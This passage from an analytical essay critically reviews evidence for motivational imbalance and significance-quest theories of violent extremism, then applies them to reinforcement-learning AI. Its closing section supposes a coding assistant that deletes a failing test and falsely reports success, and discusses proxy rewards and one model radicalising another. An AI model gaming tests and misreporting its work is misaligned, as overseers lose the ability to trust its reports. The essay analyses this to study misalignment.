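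That adjustment makes a large difference. Among the musicians, satisfaction at work had a raw correlation of −0.13 with obsessive passion, which was not statistically significant, but an adjusted coefficient of −0.38. For the basketball players, the figures were −0.11 and −0.32. This is probably because musicians who find music more fulfilling tend to be both more satisfied at work and more obsessive, which hides the opposite effect of the job in the raw correlation. The adjustment is reasonable, but it narrows the result. Of two musicians who find music equally fulfilling, the one less satisfied at work will probably be more obsessive, but musicians who are dissatisfied at work aren't clearly more obsessive than musicians in general.

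The study of various hobbies was an experiment in which participants wrote about an event outside their hobby where they either had or hadn't felt competent, close to others or free to choose. Those who recalled unmet needs then averaged 3.50 for obsessive passion on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.96 in the other group. The p-value was .049, just under the usual threshold of .05. Participants had pursued their hobbies for an average of 13 years, so a short writing exercise probably changed how they described their passion more than the passion itself.

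The Quebec study is more convincing about the order of events because 248 employees answered its questions twice, six months apart. Those whose needs were less satisfied in life in general at the start were more obsessive about their work at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial obsessiveness. But life in general includes work, so the measure doesn't cleanly separate work from the rest of life.

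Lalande and colleagues interpret obsession as compensation for needs that go unmet elsewhere. Suppose a guitarist has no friends at his job and no say in his work. His band gives him company, skill and freedom, so he comes to depend on it. This differs from the second route to imbalance, in which competing needs fade. The guitarist's need for company is as strong as ever, but only the band satisfies it. He might neglect his job and his health because so many of his needs depend on the band, even though no single need dominates. Because the band serves several needs at once, it is what the theory calls a multifinal means, which is supposed to be typical of people in balance.

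In all four studies, obsessive passion was higher when the activity satisfied more of people's needs, which fits this interpretation. To show that needs had faded, the researchers would have had to ask how much company or freedom people still wanted elsewhere, as well as how much they had.

### 248 correlations between needs and extremism

*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical combination of many studies, also centres on the difference between having a need met and wanting it met. Wood and Hales searched databases in July 2022 and screened 47,795 articles. With additional searches and a call for unpublished data, they ended up with 46 articles containing 248 correlations from 75 samples and 30,082 people. They sorted the needs into relatedness, self-esteem, reputation (which includes significance) and self-actualisation (which includes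 meaning and certainty).

| Correlations included | Number | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Satisfaction of a need | 178 | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Desire for a need | 70 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Islamist extremism | 46 | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Far-left extremism | 18 | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.14 |
| Nationalist extremism | 16 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
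| Animal rights and environmental extremism | 41 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.07 |
| General extremism | 57 | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.04 |
| Other or unspecified extremism | 70 | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 |

The overall correlation of 0.02 was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence against Kruglanski's theory. The theory predicts that extremism correlates negatively with how respected people feel and positively with how much they want respect, and averaging the two correlations makes them cancel out. When Wood and Hales separated them, both were significant and in the predicted direction.

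Both correlations were also small. If desire and extremism are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.21 means that a person with above-average desire has about a 57% chance of being above average in extremism. For a person with below-average satisfaction, the figure is about 53%. Results also varied a lot. Wood and Hales estimate that in a new population, the true correlation with desire could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.59, and the correlation with satisfaction from −0.50 to 0.36. Some of this variation may reflect people's surroundings, since Jasko, Webber and Kruglanski (2019) report in *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism* that the effect depends on social context.

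The ambition studies show a similar difference. Ambition, a kind of desire for recognition, correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.18 and 0.22, while unfair treatment correlated with it at 0.09 and −0.01. So the evidence that extreme people want recognition is better than the evidence that they have recently lost it. This is a problem for accounts that trace extremism mainly to humiliation, but the theory as a whole allows for it, because an opportunity for glory can also make the need for significance dominant.

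None of the four types of need correlated significantly with extremism overall, and the average correlation for reputation was 0.08. In a further exploratory analysis, Wood and Hales again separated desire from satisfaction. People with a stronger desire for a good reputation were more extreme (p < .001), as were people who felt they had less of one (p = .041). Wood and Hales regard this as support for Kruglanski's account. The result for desire is strong enough to take seriously, but the result for satisfaction is much weaker, because it was one of several comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

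Wood and Hales found no sign of publication bias. Small studies didn't give noticeably different results from large ones, and published results didn't differ significantly from unpublished ones. They suggest that researchers had little reason to hide weak correlations, since many of the studies were mainly about something else. But their test of small studies combined satisfaction with desire. If journals favoured strongly negative results for satisfaction and strongly positive results for desire, the two biases could cancel out, just as the correlations did. Testing satisfaction and desire separately would be more informative.

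The same problem affects the comparison of ideologies. Wood and Hales were surprised by the negative correlation for far-left extremism, and suggest that these extremists' needs may be largely satisfied. But if most of the far-left studies measured satisfaction, a correlation of −0.21 would mean that less satisfied people were more extreme, as the theory predicts. The positive correlation for Islamist extremism could come from studies that mostly measured desire. It's hard to say whether the role of needs differs between ideologies until someone compares them using the same kind of measure. Only three of the studies clearly dealt with the far right, which Wood and Hales describe as the greatest domestic terrorist threat to the United States.

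Most of the evidence is also about what people think or what they say they would do. Of the 248 correlations, 118 involved intentions or willingness and 80 involved attitudes or beliefs. Only two involved behaviour, measured by the number of people killed. Only 30 of the 248 came from extremists, such as former members of terrorist groups. The average correlation was 0.19 among extremists, just short of statistical significance, and almost exactly zero among everyone else.

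### Measuring one need is not measuring imbalance

A person can want respect badly and still be in balance if other needs are just as strong. The activist in the earlier example chose the dangerous protest when she gave significance a weight of 3 and safety and relatedness a weight of 1 each. If she gave all three needs a weight of 3, campaigning would score 12 and the protest −6, so she would campaign. She would get the same score in both cases on a questionnaire about significance alone.

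Most of the research is limited because it measures how strong one need is, or how badly it has gone unmet, and how extreme the outcome is, but not whether other needs have stopped constraining the person.

| Study | Loss or need | Outcome | Closest measure of competing needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webber and colleagues | Humiliation, reported or recalled | Extreme political views | None |
| Dugas and colleagues | Lost significance or failure | Willingness to sacrifice oneself | What people say they would give up |
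| Miklikowska and colleagues | Harassment by classmates | Radical acts | Support from teachers and parents |
| *Ambition and extreme behavior* | Ambition and unfair treatment | Willingness to make sacrifices | What people say they would give up |
| *Significance loss brings to extreme self-care related behaviors* | Feeling humiliated or disrespected | Excessive care for appearance | Obsessive minus harmonious passion |
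| Lalande and colleagues | Satisfaction of three needs | Obsessive passion | Satisfaction outside the activity |

The studies of sacrifice come fairly close, because they ask people to weigh a cause against other things they care about. But a strong preference could produce the same answers as complete shielding. A man who says he would give up his family for a cause may love them as much as ever but care about the cause more.

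Obsessive passion is probably the best of these measures, although it can't explain conflict with the rest of life, because its definition includes that conflict. Lalande and colleagues directly measured how well people's other needs were met, but not how much people still wanted to meet them.

Significance is also such a broad concept that it can be hard to tell whether someone has sacrificed a competing need for it. *Significance-Quest Theory* treats competence and autonomy as ways to achieve significance, and belonging as evidence of it. A recruit who leaves his friends for a militant group may therefore be exchanging one source of significance for another. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by studying needs that have little to do with respect, such as sleep, health and physical safety.

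Researchers could also combine the humiliation experiments with the reaction-time tests used in research on goal shielding. After recalling a humiliation, participants would take a word-recognition test that included words such as "safety" and "health", and then answer questions about extreme actions. If the theory is right, humiliation should slow their recognition of those words, and the people who slow down most should give the most extreme answers. The researchers could also remind half of the participants of their health and safety just before the final questions. If suppression is the cause, the reminder should weaken the effect of humiliation.

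The proposed measure of "extreme personality" instead covers a general proneness to imbalance, which Szumowska and colleagues say also predicts extremism in people's motivation and social lives. If the trait is general, someone who has been obsessive about dieting should be more likely than average to become obsessive about work or politics later, even if no one has humiliated them. Finding this would support the imbalance theory, but it would also suggest that the quest for significance is less important than Kruglanski thinks. Research that Petrova described in 2026 makes the trait harder to separate from that quest, because it links the trait to a strong need for social worth. Researchers would have to measure the trait and the need in the same people and see which one predicts what they do over the following years.

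## Records of violent extremists and of people who left

Court files, news reports and biographies record what extremists did, which most of the surveys don't, but the people who wrote them weren't trying to measure anyone's needs. These records are most useful for comparing extremists with one another, since hardly anyone compiles similar records on comparable people who didn't become extremists.

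### Violent and non-violent offenders in the United States

In *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016) studied 1,496 people who had radicalised in the United States and had committed ideological crimes or joined extremist organisations. Their data came from Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States, a University of Maryland database that draws on court documents, newspapers and other published sources. Most of the people were far-left, far-right or Islamist. Sixty-two percent had committed violent acts such as murder, assault or armed robbery. The rest had done things such as laundering money, committing tax fraud or taking part in illegal protests.

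The researchers looked for eleven signs of lost significance. Four concerned achievement: unemployment, an irregular work history, low social class and unfulfilled aspirations. Four concerned relationships: trouble with romantic partners, trouble with friends, expulsion from a group and a fall in social standing. The other three were childhood abuse, abuse in adulthood and other trauma.

Ten of the eleven were more common among violent offenders, and seven of these differences were statistically significant, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.23. Jasko and her colleagues combined some of the signs into an economic measure and a social one. In their simplest model, an offender with no economic failures and no relationship troubles had about a 48% chance of having been violent. The chance was about 80% for an offender with the worst score on the economic measure. Having trouble with both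 partners and friends raised it from 48% to about 69%, while trouble with only one of the two made no significant difference. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, criminal history and radical friends.

These results depend heavily on guesses about missing information. For each of the eleven signs, the records had no information on at least 55% of the offenders, and for abuse the figure was about 92%. Jasko and colleagues dropped the six signs with the most missing data from their main analysis. For the other five, they used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values many times and averages the results. This works well if, among offenders with the same other recorded variables, whether a fact is missing is unrelated to what the fact is. But reporters probably look harder for a failed marriage when writing about a murderer than when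 writing about a tax evader.

The researchers also got the same pattern when they treated every missing sign as absent, but that check doesn't help with this problem. If reporters dig more into violent offenders' lives, counting unreported troubles as absent will make violent offenders seem to have had more troubles even if they didn't. A third check, limited to offenders with at least some information about losses, also gave the same pattern and is more reassuring.

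Opportunity could also explain part of the economic result. It's hard to commit tax fraud without much income or to launder money without access to any, so poor extremists may be more violent partly because they have fewer chances to commit other crimes.

Criminologists would suggest a different explanation, called social control, in which people obey the law partly because jobs, marriages and friendships give them something to lose. An unemployed man with no friends has less to lose from a prison sentence, whether or not he feels insignificant. Becker's *When Extremists Become Violent* (2019) examined social control alongside social learning, the idea that people pick up criminal behaviour from their companions, using a larger version of the same database, with 1,757 people.

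Jasko and colleagues consider a related possibility, that hardship weakens people's motivation to follow social norms. They reply that most of the violence wasn't impulsive and took a lot of commitment. This is a good argument against the idea that these offenders had simply lost self-control, but not against social control theory, because someone with little to lose can still plan an attack carefully.

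Social control is close to the second route to imbalance, in which competing concerns fade and stop restraining a person. So the data may support the idea of weakened constraints better than the quest for significance. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare people who lost their jobs but kept their neighbours' respect with people who were humiliated but kept their jobs.

The results on friends only partly fit the theory. Offenders whose friends had taken part in violent extremism were more likely to be violent than those whose friends stuck to legal activism or non-violent crime. But offenders with no radical friends were about as likely to be violent as those with violent friends. Jasko and colleagues suggest that isolation may itself make people feel insignificant, but only around 20 of the 708 offenders with data on their friends (about 3%) had no radical friends.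 Radical relatives, whom people mostly don't choose, made no significant difference, so the link with violent friends may arise because violent people seek them out.

### Suicide attackers and their casualties

Webber, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Divergent paths to martyrdom and significance among suicide attackers*, asked whether attackers with a stronger quest for significance did more damage. They started from a list of 781 suicide attackers, excluding attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, where little information was available. They found usable information about the motives or personal lives of 219. The typical attacker was a single man in his early twenties who had finished secondary school.

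The researchers sorted what they found into signs that an attacker had lost significance and signs that he hoped to gain it.

| What the sources reported | Type of motive | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Shame, such as alleged adultery or infertility | Loss | 15 |
| Death of a partner, parent or sibling | Loss | 23 |
| Conflict with a partner or relative | Loss | 3 |
| Personal failure or unemployment | Loss | 20 |
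| Wish for religious martyrdom or holy war | Gain | 94 |
| Lack of purpose, or a wish for one | Gain | 7 |
| Payment to the attacker or his family | Gain | 7 |

By this count, 149 of the 219 attackers showed at least one motive: 91 showed only gain, 37 only loss and 21 both. (That makes 112 attackers with a gain motive, while the gain categories add up to only 108, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

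The categories are broad in a way that favors the theory. An attacker whose father had died counted as having lost significance, whatever the cause of death. Webber and colleagues argue that losing a loved one to an enemy makes a person feel powerless. They give the example of Hanadi Jaradat, who killed 21 people in a restaurant in Haifa four months after seeing Israeli forces kill her brother and her cousin. She may well have felt powerless, but grief and a wish for revenge would be enough to explain her attack without any concern for her own standing. This problem matters most for the women in the sample, whose odds of having had a death in the family were 13 times those of the men.

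Attackers with more signs of either motive killed more people, with a correlation of 0.47 after the researchers controlled for education. The correlation came entirely from the signs of gain (0.52). Signs of loss had no significant relationship with the number killed or wounded. Kruglanski later summarised the study as linking casualties to loss as well as gain, which these figures don't support.

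Nearly all of the gain category consists of a wish for martyrdom or holy war, so the finding is that attackers who reportedly had this wish killed more people. They may have tried harder, but an organisation that publicises its attackers' wish for martyrdom might also build better bombs. Webber and colleagues suggest that organisations may pick the most eager volunteers for the most important targets. They also checked whether deadlier attacks simply attracted more coverage, and found that the amount of information about an attacker was unrelated to the number of casualties.

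They also respond to critics who say that if most extremist motives count as seeking significance, the concept explains very little. They answer that the theory predicts the need will become strong after a loss or when there is an opportunity for gain, and that this prediction could turn out to be false. That's right in principle, but this study could hardly have shown it to be false. The study had no comparison group of other militants or ordinary people, and the 70 attackers with no sign of either motive might just have been poorly documented. The researchers acknowledge that their method isn't a sufficient test of the theory.

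### Politicians who weigh two values

Kruglanski and his colleagues also cite research on how politicians reason, which is closer to the idea of balance than a list of misfortunes. In *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, Tetlock (1984) analysed confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam had conducted with members of Parliament in 1967. He took ten paragraphs from each of 89 interviews and had trained scorers rate them for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A speaker who judges every policy by a single standard scores 1. Someone who recognises several considerations but doesn't connect them scores about 3. Higher scores go to speakers who explain how the considerations interact, for example by saying that the right budget depends on how welfare spending and business growth affect each other that year.

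Tetlock expected the complexity of people's reasoning to depend on how they value freedom and equality. Someone who cares much more about one can easily dismiss the other when the two conflict, but someone who cares about both equally has to work out a compromise, which takes more complex reasoning. He assumed that moderate socialists valued both highly, extreme socialists put equality first, and conservatives put freedom first, with extreme conservatives doing so most strongly.

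Moderate socialists reasoned in the most complex terms, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives reasoned in the least complex terms and did not differ significantly from each other. The differences remained after Tetlock controlled for various other beliefs and attitudes. Confidential interviews are better evidence than speeches, because a politician may simplify a speech to win votes.

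Still, Tetlock inferred the politicians' values from their positions rather than measuring them in this study. In later research on the same model, people ranked their values, and they reasoned about an issue in more complex ways when the conflicting values mattered about equally to them. This supports his explanation. But on his model, people who care little about either value should also reason simply, so simple reasoning doesn't by itself show that one value dominates.

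The bigger gap is between values and needs. A member of Parliament who wants to nationalise every major business may reason about the economy only in terms of equality and still go home to dinner with his family. His opinion is extreme, but the needs for food, safety and company constrain him as much as anyone else. Tetlock's research is therefore better evidence for a parallel between extreme opinions and motivational imbalance than for the imbalance itself.

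### The paired lives in the 2025 book

In their 2025 book, Moskalenko and Kruglanski compare the lives of Gandhi and bin Laden. They say that both men came from privileged families, were socially isolated when young, devoted themselves to one cause and gave up comfort, relationships and eventually their lives for it. Gandhi spent time alone in London and South Africa, where he sharpened his ideas about colonialism. Bin Laden rejected Western entertainment and withdrew from his peers. Gandhi's wife and son suffered physically because he rejected Western medicine. Moskalenko and Kruglanski stress that they are comparing the men's psychology and aren't suggesting moral equivalence.

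The comparison makes the theory easier to understand, but the authors chose both men because they were already known to be extreme, which is a problem if the comparison is used as evidence. Plenty of young men from rich families are lonely abroad, and most go on to ordinary careers. If such loneliness is equally common among people who never become extreme, finding it in Gandhi and bin Laden doesn't help explain why they did. The same problem applies to the book's other subjects, who include Vincent van Gogh, Mother Teresa and Jesus, according to the *Book Review* in *Perspectives on Terrorism*.

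Fame also distorts the record, because biographers tend to write about single-minded people who changed the world and rarely about those who achieved nothing. They also look for early signs of what a person later became, so they may treat an afternoon alone with a book as evidence of a solitary youth. A fairer test would measure how far one concern dominated the life of each person in a group aged about 20, and then see who became extreme. Even choosing biographies at random and having readers judge the early chapters without knowing the ending would be an improvement.

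### Why people leave

If extremists suppress their other needs, some of them should eventually leave to meet those needs. Kruglanski and colleagues cite case studies in which extremists entering their thirties found front-line activism increasingly forced and uncomfortable, especially once they began to seriously miss having a career, a family and a secure place to live. Others became exhausted or felt guilty about the harm they had done. This is roughly what the theory predicts, and it would be surprising if nobody ever left for such reasons.

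But people also change as they get older, whether or not they have suppressed anything. A man who doesn't want children at 20 may want them badly at 32. If a militant's wish for a family grows at the same age as everyone else's, suppression isn't needed to explain it. Ordinary criminals also tend to stop offending as they age, and Jasko and colleagues found that each additional year of age went with 2% lower odds that an extremist had been violent, or about 18% lower odds over ten years. Declining energy, a steady job or a disapproving spouse could all contribute to this.

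Researchers could compare militants with people of the same age and background who never joined. The theory predicts that militants will report unusually little interest in family and safety while they are active, followed by a sharper rise when they leave. Researchers would also need to interview militants who stayed. If those who stayed missed their families as much as those who left, missing one's family wouldn't explain who leaves.

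Other people leave because the group disappoints them. Former members of far-right groups describe intrigue, backstabbing and mutual suspicion. Some foreigners who went to fight in Syria and Iraq had to clean toilets, and senior members of ISIS treated them with contempt. Kruglanski and colleagues interpret this as people discovering that extremism doesn't bring significance. The fighters given menial work fit this interpretation well, because they had presumably hoped for glory. But someone who leaves because his comrades betray him may have wanted better friends rather than significance.

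Governments have tried to encourage people to leave extremism. Rehabilitation programmes in Saudi Arabia and Singapore have enlisted detainees' families, and Saudi families also take responsibility for detainees after their release. In several programmes, religious scholars argue to detainees that violence contradicts Islam. Kruglanski and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had yet to determine how these discussions affected detainees' beliefs. They pointed out that governments had released thousands of graduates of the programmes. The releases show that officials thought the graduates were safe, but they are weak evidence that the officials were right.

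The Sri Lankan programme for former members of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, offered vocational training, general education and language courses. On Kruglanski's account, these give former fighters the skills to earn respect peacefully and meet their other needs. Surveys found that support for the Tigers' struggle had fallen considerably among former members. But Kruglanski and colleagues acknowledge that the Tigers' defeat by the Sri Lankan army in 2009 could partly explain the decline, since it ended any hope of a glorious victory. To measure the programme's effect, researchers therefore have to compare detainees who received the full programme with similar detainees who received little of it.

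Even if a comparison of that kind showed that a programme worked, it would not show why. A carpentry course offers income, company, something to do all day and a way to support a family, as well as respect. Any of these could explain the result, which would support the theory only if respect turned out to matter more than the rest.

### Rival explanations

The need for significance remains an influential explanation of violent extremism, and Obaidi and Kunst (2025) treat it as a core psychological driver. Other researchers explain many of the same facts without it.

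The anthropologist Scott Atran describes some militants as devoted actors, who fight for sacred values that they refuse to trade for money or comfort. The right to return to his family's land might be such a value for a Palestinian refugee. Jeremy Ginges, Atran and their colleagues studied Israelis and Palestinians and found that people who held a value sacred were more opposed to a compromise over it when money was added to the deal. On Atran's view, such a militant fights because he thinks the cause is right, and any glory is incidental.

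Kruglanski and colleagues reply that defending a sacred value gives people significance. If people would make the same sacrifice even if nobody ever found out, that would rule out a desire for other people's admiration. But Kruglanski defines significance to include respect in one's own eyes, so he could still say that a secret martyr dies for self-respect. It's then hard to see how wanting to do what is right differs from wanting to be someone who does.

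The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues emphasise identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group. Fused people tend to say they would fight and die for their group. They keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals and regard the other members almost as family. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child hasn't necessarily stopped caring about her own life, and a fused fighter may be similar. This makes fusion easier to distinguish from motivational imbalance than sacred values are. If goal shielding explains the sacrifice, thoughts of safety should come to mind more slowly when a fighter thinks about his group, but fusion doesn't require this delay.

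The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that many people join terrorist organisations for companionship. He points out that these organisations often keep fighting when violence has failed to achieve their political aims, attack rivals who share their ideology, and invent new aims once the old ones become irrelevant. This behaviour makes sense if members mainly want to keep the group together, but would be strange if they cared only about the cause. Jasko's results on friends and relationship troubles fit this explanation about as well as they fit Kruglanski's, since lonely people have a reason to look for comrades.

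Before she wrote with Kruglanski, Moskalenko had developed another view with the psychologist Clark McCauley. They separate radical opinion from radical action and argue that people come to each in different ways. Most people who think political violence is justified never commit any. Some people who do commit it had no radical opinions when they started, and joined because of a friend or lover, for excitement, or to escape trouble at home. They may adopt the ideology later. If this is common, it's a problem for the claim that a violent narrative is necessary, at least at the beginning. It's also a reason to be careful with the many surveys that measure only opinions, because what leads someone to endorse violence may not lead them to commit it.

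### When a group meets several needs at once

Suppose an unemployed man with few friends joins a militia. It pays him, his comrades become his friends, and people in his town treat him with respect. He is in more danger than before, but most of his other needs are better met. The militia is a multifinal means, like the guitarist's band, so he might be in balance and doing something extreme only because it is the best available way to meet several ordinary needs.

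This case is a serious challenge to the theory because in it the man wants significance but is not out of balance. It also explains why people might stay for years. A life that satisfies only one need should be hard to bear, but people would be reluctant to leave one that provides money, friends and respect.

Kruglanski could reply that the militiaman's pay is a means to significance, as he says of fighters' salaries in general. Webber and colleagues reasoned the same way when they counted payments to attackers' families as a gain in significance. This is probably true of some fighters. But people also want money for food and rent, and if every benefit of membership counts as significance, then by definition the militiaman can't be serving any other need.

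A better reply would be that he is only mildly extreme. That seems right under the 2018 definition, since a man who joined for the salary and would quit for a safer job isn't very far out of balance. But under the 2017 definition he is clearly an extremist, because he deliberately breaks his society's norms against violence. With this reply, the theory would explain fanatics but not members who joined for a mixture of ordinary reasons, so it wouldn't explain all violent extremism.

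Researchers could learn more by looking at what happens when a group's benefits come apart.

| Situation | If significance dominates | If members are meeting several needs |
|---|---|---|
| The group stops paying but still honours its fighters | Most stay | Many leave |
| The group gives a fighter menial work, with the same pay and comrades | He is likely to leave | He may well stay |
| A safe civilian job offers good pay and friendly colleagues but little respect | Most refuse it | Many accept it |
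| Researchers compare members with similar people who never joined | Members care less about income, company and safety | Members care about them as much, and may be better supplied with income and company |

The existing evidence covers only parts of this. The foreign fighters who resented cleaning toilets are some evidence for significance, though they were also far from home in a war. Kruglanski and colleagues cite a study in which participants in a terrorist rehabilitation programme were more likely to give up terrorism if offered employment. They attribute this to the dignity of work, but the wages could explain it just as well. Offering some participants a well-paid job with low status and others a respected job with modest pay would help to separate the effect of dignity from that of pay.

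Suicide attackers are the hardest case for the view that militants are meeting several needs, because they can't enjoy a salary or friendships after they die. They might still die to provide for their families or to avoid letting their comrades down, but sources reported payments for only 7 of the 219 attackers in Webber's study. So motivational imbalance theory looks strongest for people who choose to die. Webber and colleagues cite figures showing that suicide attacks make up about 4% of terrorist attacks but cause 32% of the deaths. For the militants behind the other 96% of attacks, researchers would have to find out what they were getting from the group before concluding that they had sacrificed everything to one need.

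## Formal arguments about AI systems trained on a single reward

The designers of a reinforcement learning system write its reward, so they know which concerns it includes, whereas researchers who study a militia have to guess which needs it meets for its members. The designers can therefore work out what should happen if the reward leaves some concerns out. How far this reasoning applies to extremism depends on how closely a reward resembles a need.

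### Earlier comparisons between human motivation and AI

Nobody seems to have published an application of motivational imbalance theory to AI systems, so the comparison here is original, and neither psychologists nor AI researchers have checked it. The psychologist Mark Muraven came closest in two papers from 2017, a few years before the full statement of the theory. In one of them, *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, he points out that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of all others, and argues that AI agents shouldn't either. He cites the 2002 studies of goal shielding and accepts that an agent has to suppress other goals for a while to get anything done. But he proposes that this suppression should weaken the longer it lasts, even when the agent is making good progress, an effect he calls goal fatigue. A cleaning robot,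 for example, would become increasingly easy to distract until it stopped and did something else.

Muraven based the idea on research suggesting that people's self-control runs down with use. That research was already in doubt, because 23 laboratories had tried to reproduce a standard version of the effect in 2016 and found almost nothing. Engineers could still build fatigue into a machine, even if people don't have it. A bigger problem is that Muraven treats human motivation as a model of safety. His second paper, *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), argues that a system built on the goals people hold is "innately aligned with human goals", but the extremists Kruglanski describes also have human goals, and some of them kill people.

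In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, which does not use the theory, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one language model try to make another's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. The target model played a person based on a respondent to an American survey. It came to rate the belief as more important, offered more money and time for it, and expressed more willingness to go to war over it. The researchers did not test whether competing concerns weakened, and a belief can become more important without that happening.

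*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers instructed models to act as extremists, for example by having one play a fanatical voter who thinks every election is rigged. Such simulations can show how extremists affect others, but not how a system becomes extreme. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on a forum about AI risk, cites Kruglanski, but only about human fanatics.

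### Matching the theory's terms to reinforcement learning

Most of the theory's terms have a rough counterpart.

| In the theory | Closest counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Basic need | One concern in the reward, such as points for speed | An unmet need distresses a person, while a low reward need not distress a system |
| Goal | The end that the trained policy pursues, if it pursues one | This end can differ from the reward |
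| Means | An action or series of actions | This is a close match |
| Constraint | A penalty in the reward, or a fixed limit on actions | Designers have to add it |
| Motivational balance | Several concerns that all still affect the system's choices | No discomfort pulls the system back to balance |
| Motivational imbalance | One concern that settles nearly every choice | The system may never have been in balance |
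| Goal shielding | One goal stops the system from taking account of another concern it has learned | Nothing in reinforcement learning requires this |
| Quest for significance | None | The theory's main motive for violence drops out |

The most important difference between a human extremist and an AI system trained on a single reward is that the system lacks distress. Kruglanski expects extremism to be rare and usually temporary because neglected needs make people miserable. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed has no neglected needs, so it and every copy of it could stay single-minded for as long as they run.

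People and AI systems also differ in where their constraints come from. Natural selection gave people and other animals several needs, since an animal that pursued only food wouldn't live long. Nothing comparable guarantees that an AI system will have more than one goal.

Lacking the quest for significance could make AI systems either safer or more dangerous. A system with no desire for respect has no humiliation to avenge, so it would lack a common reason for joining a militia. But *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a forum post whose author expects future AI systems to be ruthless, proposes that people usually aren't ruthless because of an "Approval Reward" in the brain, which plays a large part in morality and self-image. This sounds a lot like the desire to matter, so a system without that desire would also lack a common reason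 for not hurting people. Both accounts could be right, because the effect of wanting approval depends on whose approval a person wants.

### Three reasons a concern may not limit behaviour

Suppose a company rewards a coding assistant when its programs pass a set of tests. One day it can't get a program to pass, so it deletes the test and reports success. Its concern for honesty, if it has one, did not stop it. There are three possible explanations:

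- The concern is missing, because the system never learned it.
- The concern is outweighed. It still counts against deleting the test, but passing counts for more.
- The concern is shielded. The system has learned it, but while it is pursuing a pass, honesty has no effect on its choice.

Only shielding matches the process that Kruglanski and his colleagues propose. The other two can lead to behaviour that is just as extreme.

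A system trained from scratch on a single reward, like the delivery robot rewarded only for speed, fits the first explanation. "Extremist" is probably the wrong word for such a system, because it has no other goals for the pursuit of speed to override.

A language model could fit any of the three, because it learns from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. It could still lack a concern, such as a company's unwritten rule against touching certain files. Or it could have learned honesty from that writing, and the reward for passing tests could then outweigh or suppress that honesty.

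Two complications make this harder to apply. First, a model can learn how people write about honesty, and answer questions about it very well, without honesty ever affecting what it does. Such a model would lack honesty as a motive. Second, training might erase a concern completely. That would resemble the theory's other route to imbalance, in which a competing need fades, rather than shielding, because no concern would be left to suppress.

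To tell the explanations apart, researchers could offer the assistant an honest way to get the same reward with no extra effort, like the safer protest offered to the activist in the earlier example. An assistant that gives honesty any weight will take the honest way, so if it is indifferent between the two, the concern for honesty is either missing or shielded. Researchers could then test the assistant on other tasks. Honesty there would suggest that it has the concern and that something about the original tests suppresses it.

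This second check could mislead them, though. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards into those that give concerns the wrong relative importance, use the wrong measure of a concern, or measure a concern in only some of the situations where it matters. If the company had penalised dishonesty only in conversations with customers, the assistant might never have learned to be honest in coding tasks. It would then be honest with customers but dishonest when coding, even without shielding. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how strongly the assistant tries to pass, for instance by changing its instructions. Under shielding, trying harder to pass should make it lose interest even in an honest alternative that has no drawbacks.

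### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

Mathematicians can say more about missing concerns than about shielded ones, because studying missing concerns doesn't require knowing how the system works internally. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it is harmful to keep increasing a proxy reward, which measures only part of what its designers want.

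In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot's proxy reward depends on only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- More of any attribute is better for the person, but takes up more of some limited resource.
- The proxy reward always rises when an attribute it covers rises.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy reward as high as it can go.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

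They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out is at its lowest level. Suppose that an omitted attribute, such as clean air, were still above its minimum. Even with nothing against clean air, the robot could then get a higher reward by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise something the reward does cover. The state would therefore not be final.

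The result might be harmless if the lowest level of clean air is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when it isn't harmless. It requires that, for any level of overall value, the possible states of the world that reach that level form a compact set. Here this means roughly that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, for example when each extra unit of a good adds less value while the resources it uses don't shrink towards zero. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push overall value below any given level, whatever method it uses to increase the reward. They also prove the converse, that without the condition this guarantee doesn't hold for at least some incomplete rewards.

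"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with made-up starting scores, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement and lowers the other two, the total climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5. A company that checked its results early would therefore conclude that the reward was working well. The total then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

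The loss stops at 14.1 because, under this formula, pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can keep falling and keep freeing resources.

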